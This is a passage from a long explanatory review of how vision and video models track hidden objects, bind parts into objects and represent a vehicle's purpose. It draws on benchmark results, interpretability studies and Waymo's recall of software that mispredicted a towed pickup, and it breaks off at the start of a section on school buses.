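Here $d_{\text{absent}}$ and $d_{\text{present}}$ are the prediction's distances from the versions without and with the ball, and $d_{\text{between}}$ is the distance between those versions. A positive $e$ favours the ball. For ViT-H, $e$ went from +0.014 to −0.030, so a small movement changed the answer in nearly every scene, just as a small change in scores can switch a label when "truck" and "bus" are nearly tied. When no ball had ever been drawn, $e$ was −0.094, well below −0.030, so the model had kept a trace of the ball that was still there three and a half seconds later. The trace was too weak to bring the prediction closer to the version with the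 ball than to the version without it.

A further test showed the ball after the gap as well as before it, with the ball further along its path in the last four frames. A person seeing this would conclude that the ball had been there all along. ViT-H's prediction changed only in the step just before the ball reappeared, where its score rose from 0 to 15 per cent.

A probe, a small classifier trained to read one fact from a network's internal activity, could always detect from the encoder's activity whether a ball was present. When a box closed over the ball and moved off, a probe could still detect from the encoder's activity for the box whether the ball was inside, with 91 to 100 per cent accuracy over the next 3.5 seconds. The encoder processes the whole clip at once, including the frames before the box closed, so this isn't a lasting memory.

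The predictor works from the same clip but used little of this information. Half a second after the box had closed, the encoder's probe detected a ball in the predictor's output in 2 per cent of scenes, and after longer delays it detected none. Another probe, trained on the predictor's output, distinguished scenes with a ball from scenes without one at least 99 per cent of the time. The output therefore contained some information about the ball, but not in the form the encoder uses for a ball that is present.

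The result also depends on how much of the rest of the picture the model receives. Meta trained V-JEPA 2 with about 90 per cent of each video hidden in blocks that stay in place for the whole clip. The main test hides only one strip, and only after the split. When Xie and Alanwar imitated the training conditions more closely, ViT-H kept the moving ball for 1.1 seconds in at least 87 per cent of scenes. ViT-L and ViT-g still lost it within 0.3 seconds.

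One possible reason is that the predictor can fill a gap from the visible patches around it at the same moment, without using the past. Xie and Alanwar offer this only as a hypothesis, and one of their results counts against it. When they trained the predictor on synthetic scenes with this kind of block, it learned to keep track of a moving ball for 1.6 seconds.

Two other kinds of model were also tested. VideoMAE, which reconstructs missing pixels, kept almost nothing. Cosmos-Predict1, which predicts each piece of a video from the pieces before it, predicted that a ball would still be in a box that had stayed still for two seconds, but not in a box that had moved.

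### Training a model to keep the ball

V-JEPA 2's predictor can quickly learn to do better. Xie and Alanwar trained it for 3,000 steps on drawn scenes in which a ball enters a box that later opens. Before this training, the ViT-H version predicted the ball inside a moving box in at most 5 per cent of scenes. Afterwards it did so in every scene, for as long as 2.9 seconds. It didn't predict a ball in boxes that had never held one, or after the ball had left the picture.

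The training scenes came from the same drawing program as the test, so a perfect score is less impressive than it sounds. With backgrounds taken from real video, the score was 85 to 97 per cent. The retrained model also kept predicting the ball in the test with the strip, even when the last frames showed that it was gone. It did so in 65 to 100 per cent of scenes for the first 1.6 seconds of the gap. Cruise's software made a similar mistake when it kept predicting that the hidden front of a bus would drive on.

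Training affects what a model learns about hidden objects. Xie and Alanwar trained ViT-L further on real video, hiding parts of it with the kind of blocks that Meta had used. The model then kept track of a hidden moving ball for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds but still usually lost a stationary one. When they added a few container scenes and blocks that hide a region only from some moment onwards, it kept track of a stationary ball to the end of the clip. But it now tended to predict that a moving ball would stop where it was last visible, which, like the earlier loss of stationary balls, would be a strange expectation in an infant.

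The container training also raised ViT-H's score on IntPhys from 84.2 to 93.3 per cent. That looks like confirmation that IntPhys measures object permanence, but it isn't. Xie and Alanwar gave copies of the model other kinds of extra training and compared their IntPhys scores with their predictions for hidden balls:

| Extra training | IntPhys | Moving ball, hidden for 1.07 s | Ball in a closed box |
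|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | 3% | 17% at most |
| Balls in containers | 93.3% | – | 100% |
| Moving objects, no hidden box interiors to predict | 94.3% | 88% | 30% at most |
| Objects that never move | 93.8% | 18% | 30% at most |
| Objects that jump to a random place in every frame | 88.7% | 58% | 30% at most |

A model trained on objects that never move gained almost as much on IntPhys as one trained on moving objects, but it usually lost track of a moving ball within about a second. Even training on objects that jump about at random raised the score. In another experiment, the model trained on real hands closing over a coin and learned to distinguish a hand that held a coin from one whose coin had been taken away, though the researchers could test this on only a few film clips. But its IntPhys score fell to about 30 per cent, well below chance.

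These comparisons weaken the case that V-JEPA's 98 per cent score shows that it expects hidden objects to persist, but they don't refute it. Xie and Alanwar used a simpler scoring rule for most of their comparisons. When they tried to follow Garrido and colleagues' rule, ViT-H scored 70 per cent, against the 87 to 98 per cent published for V-JEPA models. Their version of the rule varied only how many earlier frames the model received, whereas Garrido and colleagues also varied the length of each stretch of video and how many frames they skipped.

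Their study has other limits. All of its curves for hidden balls come from one drawing program, with one row and one speed. Each point on the curves is based on 60 scenes, so a score near 50 per cent could be off by 13 percentage points in either direction. They haven't run the two-version test on real videos of objects going out of sight or on V-JEPA 2.1, the model's successor. The paper is a preprint from October 2026, so other groups still need to check the findings.

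### Human ratings of video generators

A video generator must also produce the frames in which the hidden object returns. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a test of this, called WROP, in *Training Object Permanence in World Models*. It has 150 kinds of animated scene, some with hidden objects and others with solid objects that collide, fall or meet a barrier. The generator receives the first half of a clip, usually 2.5 seconds long, with a text description, and has to produce what happens next.

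In a video generated by Google's Gemini Omni Flash, three coloured balls roll into a tunnel in parallel lanes and four come out. In another scene, a ball lies under the front one of three identical cups on a turntable, which then makes half a turn and carries that cup to the back. Seedance 2.5's video showed the turn correctly, but the cup now at the front was lifted to reveal the ball. The hidden ball still existed in this video, but it was under the wrong cup.

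To compare 14 generators, Zhang and colleagues showed 20 people pairs of videos without saying which generator had made them. The raters chose the better video or called the two about equal. The researchers turned 361 of these judgements into Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. If two generators have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected share of comparisons that A wins, counting ties as half, is

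$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Wan 3.0 Prime and MiniMax H3 shared first place with a score of 1,724. PWM-WROP, which Zhang and colleagues trained on 1.5 million clips of the same 150 kinds of scene, came third with 1,680. The margins of error of these three models overlap widely. MAGI-1 came last with 1,248, so either of the leaders should beat it about 94 per cent of the time.

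These ratings don't measure how often any generator handles a hidden object correctly. The scale sets the average at 1,500 whatever the quality of the videos. If all 14 generators lost the ball in every clip, the one whose errors looked least bad would still rank first. Raters also had to judge together whether the video matched the description, whether it moved naturally, and whether objects persisted, so a generator could gain points with smooth motion. Raters compared each pair of generators on only about four clips.

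The generators also did different tasks. Some continue the clip from its last frame. Others, including the two top-rated ones, make a new version of the whole event. A third group repaints the original clip frame by frame, which makes it hard to show what happens after the clip ends. A low rating for a generator in this third group may reflect the method more than what the model has learned about objects.

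PWM-WROP's third place suggests that training on such scenes helps with other scenes of the same kinds. Zhang and colleagues didn't rank the model that PWM-WROP was built from, so the size of the improvement is unknown. PWM-WROP did best with hidden objects but came only eighth on collisions, which fits the idea that a model can learn one expectation about objects without the other.

### Objects outside the picture

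An object can also go out of sight by leaving the frame. *Can 4D Foundation Models Remember?* (He, Averbuch-Elor and Ma, 2026) tested 12 models that turn a video into a three-dimensional scene that changes over time, the fourth dimension. A user can then view the scene from other angles.

A normal video doesn't show what an object did after it left the frame, so there is nothing to compare a model's answer with. He and colleagues solved this with 360-degree videos, which record every direction at once. They gave the model an ordinary view cropped from the video, in which the object leaves the frame halfway through. They then asked the model for a view that follows the object and compared the result with the real recording.

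The permanence score is the share of frames in which a tracker can follow the object and a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, also detects it. GEN3C and 4DGT both scored about 96 per cent while a moving object was in the input view. After it left, GEN3C's score fell to 87 per cent and 4DGT's to 4 per cent.

GEN3C first projects what it has received onto the new view and then fills the gaps, so it carries some of the old picture forward. Keeping an object in existence is still easier than placing it correctly. On a separate position score, which counts only frames where the tracker found the object, GEN3C fell from 89 to 65. Some of that drop may be unavoidable, since a cyclist can turn a corner after leaving the frame, which no model could detect.

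He and colleagues also compared the object's appearance with the real recording, and again every model they could compare did worse once the object was out of view. They suspect this is because objects in the training videos mostly stay in the frame. These results come from real scenes rather than drawn balls, and they support the same distinction between following a visible object and keeping track of it after it disappears.

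### The shell game

The shell game tests whether a viewer can tell identical objects apart, which none of the tests above concentrates on. Someone hides a ball under one of three identical cups, shuffles the cups and asks where the ball is. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) turns this into a test called VET-Bench and adds a second task, in which the viewer has to follow a card after it is turned face down. The videos are synthetic, and no single frame shows which object is the target or that two objects have swapped places, so a model has to follow the movement.

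The cups stay in view throughout the game, so a model could solve it by remembering which cup the ball went under and following that cup. Solving it is therefore weak evidence that the model expects the ball to go on existing while hidden. The game is a much better test of whether a model can keep track of one object among others that look exactly the same.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ask About the Right Moment*, tested a range of vision-language models on VET-Bench and on 107 real videos of cup games. They also used *TOC-Bench* (2026), which has questions about objects in real videos, such as how often something disappeared or the order in which things happened.

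| | Synthetic cups | Synthetic cards | Real cup games | TOC-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33% | 33% | 33% | 30% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 32% | 38% | 36% | 37% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 34% | 40% | 36% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 94% | 96% | 68% | 48% |
| GPT-6.1 | 100% | 100% | 93% | 53% |
| Molmo2, trained on synthetic games | 92% | 90% | 33% | 39% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B with a tracker | 100% | 100% | 52% | 49% |

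Open models, which anyone can download, did about as well as guessing on the synthetic games. The largest had 397 billion parameters, so size alone didn't solve the problem. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 got all 100 synthetic videos right. It could in principle have memorised answers to the real cup games, but it still scored 91 per cent when Yang and colleagues mirrored those videos left to right. It is therefore out of date to claim that vision-language models in general can't keep identical objects apart.

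The specially trained Molmo2 solved at least 90 per cent of the drawn games but did no better than guessing with real cups, so success on synthetic tests may not carry over to real objects. Xie and Alanwar's container training might have the same weakness.

Yang and colleagues' own method combines a tracker with a language model. The tracker, from SAM 2.1, numbers every cup and follows it through the shuffle, but has no information about which one hides the ball. The language model only has to give the number of the ball's cup just after the ball went under it, and the program then looks up where that cup ended. With this help, the small Qwen3-VL-8B, which had been able to recognise the right cup at that moment but not follow it through the shuffle, went from 28 to 100 per cent on the synthetic cups.

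The language model could also make the result worse. When Yang and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B the tracker's answer together with the shuffled video, its score on the synthetic cups dropped to 38 per cent because the model relied on its own mistaken reading of the video. With the tracker, GPT-6.1's score on the real cup games fell from 93 to 71 per cent.

TOC-Bench remains difficult for all of them. The TOC-Bench paper reports that current models perform far below humans, especially at counting events, putting them in order and answering questions that depend on an object's identity. Few of the benchmark's questions require a model to pick out one of several look-alikes, so success at the shell game doesn't help much. Giving the open models the tracker's timeline of when each object was visible raised their scores by 9 to 18 percentage points. Even with the timeline, GPT-6.1, which had solved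 every synthetic shell game, answered only 58 per cent of the questions correctly, up from 53 per cent without it.

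## What inside a network stands for a bus?

Xie and Alanwar found that a probe could detect a hidden ball from the activity of V-JEPA 2's encoder even when the predictor made little use of that information. A network's output, including a classifier's label, can therefore leave out much of what the network contains. To find whatever stands for a bus in a classifier, researchers have to examine the layers before the label. Each layer has many units, and each unit produces a number that depends on the picture. Researchers have several ways to find out what those numbers track.

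### Exciting images, probes and interventions

The simplest method is to run a large collection of pictures through the network and note which ones give a unit its highest values. If nearly all of them show wheels, the unit may be a wheel detector, or it may respond to something that usually appears with wheels, such as a strip of road. To check, researchers can start from noise and adjust the pixels a little at a time to raise the unit's value. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) points out that everything in the finished picture is there because it raised that value, so the picture shows what causes the unit to respond.

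Researchers can use a probe, which is a small classifier, to test whether a layer carries information about buses. They record the layer's activity for a few thousand pictures, train the probe to use that activity to separate pictures with buses from the rest, and test it on new pictures. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in that layer, but the network may not use it. For instance, a layer might carry information about the time of day because daylight affects the whole picture, even though no label depends on the time of day.

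A powerful probe may also learn to recognize buses itself. The raw pixels contain everything the network receives about a bus, so a large enough probe could find buses in them without the network's calculations. Researchers therefore keep probes small and compare them with simple baselines.

To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers have to intervene. They set a unit to zero, or replace its value with the one from another picture, and see whether the output changes. If removing the signal for a row of side windows turns "bus" into "truck", the network was using that signal. Interventions can mislead too, because they may produce activity that no real picture would cause, and the output may change only because the network is damaged. A good control is to repeat the intervention on randomly chosen units.

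### A car detector in InceptionV1

Olah and colleagues studied InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. One of its middle-to-late layers contains a unit that responds to cars. They explained this response by examining the weights, the fixed numbers that determine how much each earlier unit raises or lowers the car unit's activation. The car unit combines earlier detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies. It responds to wheels at the bottom of the area it covers and windows at the top.

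Suppose, using made-up weights, that a unit adds 2 for each window in the upper half or wheel in the lower half, and subtracts 1 for each one in the wrong half. A car with one window and two wheels in the usual places scores $2 + 2 + 2 = 6$. The same car lying on its roof scores $-1 - 1 - 1 = -3$, which the network would turn into 0. A unit that only counted parts would give 6 both times. This kind of sensitivity to position may help explain why the classifier that Alcorn and colleagues tested failed on a school bus lying on its roof, although they used a later version of Inception and did not trace the error to particular units.

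The car unit is evidence that a classifier can represent parts in a particular arrangement. It is weaker evidence that the classifier represents anything specific to cars, because a bus also has windows above its wheels. A unit like this could respond to both cars and buses, and the network would then need other features to tell them apart.

InceptionV1 also has units for dog heads. Some respond to heads facing left and others to heads facing right, and the two groups inhibit each other. Later units combine their signals and respond to a head facing either way. If a network had similar units for buses, its internal signal for a bus could stay fairly steady while the bus turned.

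In the layer after the car unit, however, Olah and colleagues found that the network spreads information about cars across several units that mainly respond to dogs, rather than keeping it in one unit. They call this superposition and suggest that it lets a network store more features than it has units. It works as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. Another unit in the same network responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A search for a single bus unit may therefore fail even if the network has plenty of information about buses, because that information may lie in a combination of units.

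### Texture and small patches

Other studies suggest that classifiers can do without much of this structure. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built classifiers called BagNets that cannot use the arrangement of parts across a picture. A BagNet calculates how strongly each small patch supports each category and then takes the average:

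$$z_c = \frac{e_c(1) + e_c(2) + \dots + e_c(n)}{n}$$

Here $z_c$ is the score for category $c$, $n$ is the number of patches, and $e_c(p)$ is the evidence for $c$ in patch $p$. The order of the patches does not affect the average.

A BagNet using patches 33 pixels wide, in pictures 224 pixels wide, ranked the correct category among its top five 87.6 per cent of the time. With patches 17 pixels wide, it did so 80.5 per cent of the time, about as often as AlexNet. Small patches work partly because photographs contain convenient clues. For example, BagNets often recognise a tench, a large fish, by the fingers in front of it, because people hold up their catch for the camera. Brendel and Bethge note that five loose wheels would give a BagNet more evidence of a bicycle than a photograph of a bicycle would.

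BagNets show that a classifier can score well without using the overall arrangement, but ordinary classifiers may still use it. Brendel and Bethge therefore tested VGG-16, a standard network, on pictures scrambled to keep local textures but destroy overall shapes. Its accuracy fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 per cent, although people found many of them very hard to recognise. Deeper networks seemed to combine information over larger areas.

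*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people and four networks classify objects by shape or by texture. A program gave one object the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, and the people and networks chose among 16 categories, including car and truck. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 per cent of the time, ResNet-50 22.1 per cent and GoogLeNet 31.2 per cent.

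GoogLeNet is another name for InceptionV1, so a design that can contain a car detector sensitive to arrangement usually followed texture here. These findings are compatible because a network can represent an arrangement and still give more weight to other evidence. Training affects that weighting. When Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, its share of shape choices rose from 22 to 81 per cent.

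Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the elephant-skinned cat was an unfair test. The texture covered the background as well as the object, which gave the networks more evidence for the texture, and it also carried colours and pieces of outline. People answered by clicking on small silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

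Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much of its original accuracy each classifier kept. When they smoothed away texture, a ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80 per cent. When they cut the pictures into nine pieces and shuffled them, it kept 83 per cent. With 36 pieces it kept only 28 per cent, while people kept 76 per cent.

This pattern fits the car detector fairly well. Shuffling nine large pieces often leaves some windows above some wheels, while shuffling 36 small ones mostly separates them. But shuffling also creates edges between the pieces that ordinary photographs don't contain, and these may cause some of the drop.

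A ResNet-50 with modern training kept 62 per cent in the 36-piece test, and ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network, kept 65. Some other designs still depended heavily on small-scale shape. Networks trained on pictures together with text were the closest to people. The claim that image classifiers in general recognise only textures is therefore out of date, though none of these tests covers the systems of 2026.

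Burgert and colleagues also cite earlier studies which found that the deep layers of convolutional networks contain information about shape that the networks don't consistently use to classify images. A probe would detect shape in those layers, but the label might still depend on texture.

### Which parts belong to the same thing

The binding problem is that a network could detect every part and colour in a scene and still not represent which of them go together. Suppose a frame shows a white bus next to a red truck. If the network had only separate units for "white", "red", "bus" and "truck", all four would be active, just as they would be for a red bus next to a white truck.

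People also sometimes match a feature to the wrong object. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell, Rane and colleagues, 2024) describes how people who are rushed or distracted may report a red square after seeing a green square and a red circle. A separate unit for every combination of features would prevent such errors, but ten colours and ten kinds of vehicle would then need 100 units instead of 20.

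Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested whether vision transformers carry information about which parts of a picture belong together. A vision transformer cuts the picture into a grid of patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers. Layer by layer, it updates each list using the lists for the other patches. Li and colleagues trained a probe to take two of these lists, $x$ and $y$, and estimate the probability that the patches belong to the same object:

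$$P(\text{same object}) = \sigma(x^{\top} W_1^{\top} W_2\, y + b)$$

The probe learns the matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ and the number $b$, and the function $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. Because the formula multiplies numbers from one patch by numbers from the other, it can measure how well the two patches match. A simpler probe that only added the numbers did much worse.

Most pairs of patches in the test came from different objects, so a program that always answered "different" would have been right 72.6 per cent of the time.

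| Network | Training | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | Matching different views of the same picture, without labels | 90.2% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet labels | 84.2% |
| CLIP | Pictures with text | 82.9% |
| MAE | Filling in missing patches | 76.3% |

The ViT-L trained on ImageNet labels is an ordinary single-image classifier, but a probe can extract information from its activity about which patches of a frame form one object. This is evidence against the broadest reading of Peters and Kriegeskorte's statement that networks of this kind "lack any concept of an object", although having such information is not enough for having a concept.

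The probe might have succeeded only by recognising that two patches both looked like parts of a car. To check, Li and colleagues trained another probe that first assigned each patch to a category and then compared the categories. This probe was less accurate. They also tested DINOv2 on a picture containing two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. The same-object probe increasingly separated the individual cars in the middle layers, then increasingly grouped all the red cars together in later layers.

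Li and colleagues suggest that the network uses position to keep similar objects apart and discards it once it is no longer useful. They describe only one picture of this kind. But if the pattern is general, then by the last layer, where the label is produced, information about the kind of object has partly replaced information about which individual it is.

Li and colleagues also used the probe to find the part of each patch's activity in DINOv2 that carries the same-object signal, and shuffled that part among the patches. They then retrained a small program to outline objects from the altered activity and scored its outlines from 0 to 100. The score for outlining individual objects fell from 35.1 to 28.2, and the score for categories fell from 44.1 to 39.2. When they instead gave all the patches of an object that object's average signal, the score for individual objects rose from 35.1 to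 37.0.

These scores show that the signal is useful to the outlining program. Shuffling the signal raised DINOv2's error on its own training task from 0.618 to 0.675, which is better evidence that the network itself uses it. But the shuffled part may also have carried other information, so shuffling an equally large, unrelated part would be a useful comparison. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they only assume the probe separates the signal cleanly, and they do not claim to have shown that binding causes better performance.

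The probe's 90 per cent accuracy may also overstate how well the network groups patches into objects. Two patches of the same object are usually close together, so a probe can score well by grouping neighbours. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that accuracy for pairs from the same object fell from 97.5 per cent for the smallest objects to 61.6 per cent for the largest, mainly because the signal weakened as the patches got further apart. The network may therefore be less able to represent a bus as one object when it fills the frame than when it is far away.

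Singal's probe also wrongly joined two objects 12 to 13 percentage points more often when they were of the same class. A simple measure of patch similarity gave a gap of only 5 or 6 points, so similarity alone doesn't explain the error. The signal seems to mix information about the individual object with information about its class, which would make two buses in a queue hard to tell apart. Partly hidden objects were no harder than others once Singal allowed for their size. Singal is an independent researcher working alone, and other groups still need to check these results.

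### Binding errors in vision-language models

Vision-language models have made errors much like those of people in a hurry. Campbell and colleagues asked four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whether a picture contained a particular shape. The models were always right when the shape was the only green object among red ones, even when there were 50 others. Finding a green L among red Ls and green Ts requires combining colour with shape, and on this task the models were right about 90 per cent of the time with five objects and did much worse as the number grew.

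Campbell and colleagues also asked the models to describe scenes. The models made more errors when a scene contained more sets of objects like a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle, which could lead a model to report a yellow X that wasn't there. They take these errors as evidence that the models represent colour and shape as separate, reusable parts, since a network that stored every combination separately should not mix them up.

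*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) reports direct evidence of this in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When the model searched for a green T, for example, its attention went mainly to objects that shared the target's colour or shape. *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning* (2025) adds visual structure to the picture before the model receives it, to try to reduce such errors.

According to *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026), artificial models are still markedly worse than the brain at binding, especially in cluttered scenes. But the studies it cites date from 2025 or earlier, and the newest models may not fail in the same way. GPT-6.1 got a perfect score on the synthetic shell games, although following identical cups is a different task from matching colours to shapes.

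### Sparse autoencoders and features that flicker

Superposition makes single units hard to interpret, so researchers use sparse autoencoders, small extra networks that describe another network's activity in terms of a much larger set of features. The autoencoder has to rebuild the original activity for each patch from only a few active features, which encourages each feature to stand for one thing. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, expands 768 numbers per patch into 8,192 features and trains the autoencoder to keep most of them inactive.

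Dokme and Vishwanath (2026) applied the method to video in *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*. Their autoencoder had 6,144 features and kept only the 64 strongest for each patch. One feature responded to flat surfaces in many scenes, and another to a hand pushing something off a table.

The autoencoder's features also flickered. Their average correlation between one frame and the next was only 0.277, compared with 0.435 for DINOv2's original activity. Dokme and Vishwanath trace this to the rule that keeps exactly the 64 strongest features. If the 64th and 65th are nearly tied, a tiny change in the picture can swap them, just as a near-tie between "truck" and "bus" can change the label. A feature for a hand pushing an object might be active in frame 3, disappear in frame 4 and return in frame 6. A researcher using such an autoencoder to study a label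 change could therefore see a sudden switch in features when the network's own activity had changed only slightly.

Dokme and Vishwanath reduced the flicker by training the autoencoder to use similar features at the same position in neighbouring frames. One version reached a correlation of 0.462, higher than that of the original activity, but it rebuilt that activity less accurately. Even perfectly steady features would not necessarily follow an object, because the same position may show a passing bus in one frame and the road in the next.

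They also tested which features mattered to a probe that recognised actions. Removing the ten features that the probe weighted most heavily cut its accuracy from 20.2 to 10.9 per cent, while removing ten random ones had almost no effect. This shows that the probe relied on those features, but not that DINOv2 does, because the test left DINOv2 unchanged.

Evidence of internal features that follow particular objects is better in models designed or trained to follow them. *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery* (2024) examines a model trained to track objects through occlusion and finds groups of internal features that respond to collisions or follow the container that hides an object.

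Other video models have slots, which are lists of numbers that each represent one object. A slot resembles an object file, but it can lose its contents when the object is hidden. *iSEE* (2026) explains why. In the standard design, every slot receives a full update from the picture in every frame. If a lorry hides a bus, the bus's slot therefore fills with patches of whatever is now at the bus's last position. The update also changes the slot's record of the bus's appearance, because the slot stores appearance and position together. *iSEE* stores them separately to avoid this.

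### From "truck" to "bus"

None of these studies recorded what happened inside a network as its label changed from "truck" to "bus". The network could switch from one description of the vehicle to a very different one, or a small change could occur in features that trucks and buses mostly share. The last step of the calculation shows that a small change can be enough. In a typical classifier, each label's score is a weighted sum of the activity $h$ in the layer before, plus a constant, so the gap between two scores is

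$$z_{\text{bus}} - z_{\text{truck}} = (w_{\text{bus}} - w_{\text{truck}}) \cdot h + (b_{\text{bus}} - b_{\text{truck}})$$

where $w$ stands for a label's weights and $b$ for its constant. Any feature with the same weight for both labels cancels out. Suppose there are only three features and the constants are zero:

| | Wheels | Large flat side | Row of windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight for truck | 1 | 2 | 0 |
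| Weight for bus | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Activity in frame 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Activity in frame 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.55 |

The truck score is 3 in both frames, while the bus score rises from 2.9 to 3.1, so the label changes from truck to bus. Two of the three features stay the same, and the third changes by only 0.1. In a case like this, the network's description of a big wheeled vehicle is largely stable, and only its estimate of the windows has changed.

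Some label changes probably involve more than a small change in one feature, which is unlikely to make a network almost certain that a fire engine is a school bus. Azulay and Weiss found that one-pixel shifts changed labels more often when they used deeper layers, so a tiny difference in the picture can grow as it passes through the network.

The label may also change without changing how the network groups an object's parts. In the ViT-L trained on ImageNet labels, the same-object signal was strongest about two-fifths of the way through the network, long before the layer that produces the label. The network could still group the wheels and windows as one object at that point, even as "truck" and "bus" swapped rank in the final scores.

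Researchers could test this by copying activity from the "truck" frame into the "bus" frame, a few features at a time, until the label changed to "truck". If a few features were enough, the original change was a small shift. If most of the activity had to be replaced, the network had switched to a different description. Researchers would also need to measure how much the activity changes between frames when the label stays the same.

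Neither result would show that a single-image classifier was following the vehicle. In a model that processes several frames together, researchers could train a probe to detect whether patches from different frames belong to the same object. If the probe still matched the vehicle's patches from before and after the label changed, and disrupting the signal it used made the model lose track of the vehicle, this would be good evidence that the model represented one vehicle and had changed only its description of it.

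## Do these systems represent what a vehicle is for or what it is doing?

A network could group a vehicle's wheels and windows into one object and follow it through traffic without any information about what the vehicle is for. A city bus and a large delivery truck are both long boxes on wheels with a flat front, and they differ mainly in that the bus carries people and the truck carries goods. A bus usually has rows of windows because it carries people, but the windows are only a sign of that purpose, since the bus still carries people when an advertiser covers them with opaque film.

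Training a classifier on pictures and category names never directly tests whether it represents what a vehicle is for. If a network has learned that windows go with "bus", its training penalty is the same whether or not it also contains information about passengers. The people who label the pictures know what buses are for, so purpose has some indirect influence. They may label a windowless prison bus "bus" because it carries people, but the network can reproduce that label by learning what prison buses look like.

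### Appearance, role and purpose

A system might represent a vehicle's appearance, its present role or its intended purpose. The role is what the vehicle is doing in a situation, and the purpose is what people made or adapted it to do. The three can vary separately:

| Vehicle | Appearance | Present role | Intended purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| City bus at a stop | Bus | Taking on passengers | Carrying passengers |
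| City bus behind a tow truck | Bus | Another vehicle's load | Carrying passengers |
| City bus in a flood | Bus | Shelter | Carrying passengers |
| School bus rebuilt as a food truck | Bus | Parked for the night | Selling food |

A vehicle's role usually matters most to a driver over the next few seconds. Knowing the vehicle's purpose helps to predict its role, because a driver who knows that buses carry passengers will expect people to step out from in front of a stopped bus.

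### Recognising a chair by its function

Engineers tried to make programs recognise objects by their function long before today's classifiers. *Achieving Generalized Object Recognition through Reasoning about Association of Function to Structure* (1991), by the computer scientists Louise Stark and Kevin Bowyer, described a program that recognised chairs without a stored model of any chair. The program received a three-dimensional description of an object's surfaces and checked whether a person could sit on the object. The object needed a roughly level surface of the right size and height, with free space above it, and had to stay upright under a sitter's weight. The program also looked for surfaces that could support a back or arms, and used them to sort chairs into types. Stark and Bowyer tested it on more than 100 objects, and its answers mostly agreed with people's.

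The program could in principle recognise a chair of a new design, which a classifier that relies on familiar shapes might miss. But it started from a complete and accurate shape, which a photograph doesn't provide, and it ignored material, so a paper chair would pass. It also tested what a person could do with an object, not what the object was made for. For example, a person can sit on a sturdy crate of the right height, even though it was made to hold apples.

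The psychologist James Gibson used the word "affordances" for the actions that an object offers a creature. They depend on the creature as well as the object, so a low wall may be a seat for an adult and a hiding place for a toddler. *AFFORDANCE20Q* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes affordance reasoning as inferring possible actions from properties such as shape and material, but Gibson thought that people perceive affordances directly, without first classifying the object. On his view, a driver could see that people might climb out of the side of a vehicle without deciding whether it was a truck or a bus.

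Researchers now look inside vision networks for information about affordances, the actions an object allows. *Probing and Bridging Geometry-Interaction Cues for Affordance Reasoning in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) examines two sources of this information, the shapes of an object's parts and the ways people handle the object. Networks with better information about shape also had richer representations of parts. According to the paper, methods that use pictures with text often fail to separate an object's function from its category. A network that finds "something to sit on" may therefore be recognizing the category "chair" rather than the function.

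### The pickup that two Waymo cars hit

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix, Arizona, was driving straight along the shared turn lane in the middle of the road, pulling a pickup truck backwards. The pickup stuck out into the lane to the right. A driverless car from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, came up from behind in that lane and hit the pickup with its front left side. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speeds, and nobody was hurt. This account comes from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety.

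Because the pickup was travelling backwards, the wheels that steer it were at the rear. They pointed to one side, so the pickup moved at an angle instead of directly behind the tow truck. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the collisions to this "persistent orientation mismatch", which caused the software to predict the pickup's movement wrongly. Waymo updated the software and issued a recall covering 444 vehicles.

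Neither account mentions a labelling error. "Pickup truck" would have been the right label in every frame, but the car could not have worked out from that label where the pickup was going.

Waymo does not say what movement its software predicted for the pickup, or whether the software had detected that the pickup was being towed. The software may have treated the pickup as if someone were driving it and predicted that it would go where pickups usually go, much as Uber's software gave each class of object its own goal. Or it may have linked the two vehicles but predicted that the pickup would swing into line behind the tow truck, as a trailer does. The filing fits the second explanation slightly better because it limits the defect to vehicles towed at an angle. However, a pickup directly behind a tow truck moves much as it would if someone were driving it, so software with no representation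 of towing could also predict its movement correctly.

### Waymo cars and stopped school buses

Because children may be crossing, US drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm, a stop sign that swings out from the bus's side. From the autumn of 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly passed such buses. The fault described in the regulators' documents was neither a failure to recognise school buses nor a lack of any information in the software about what they are for.

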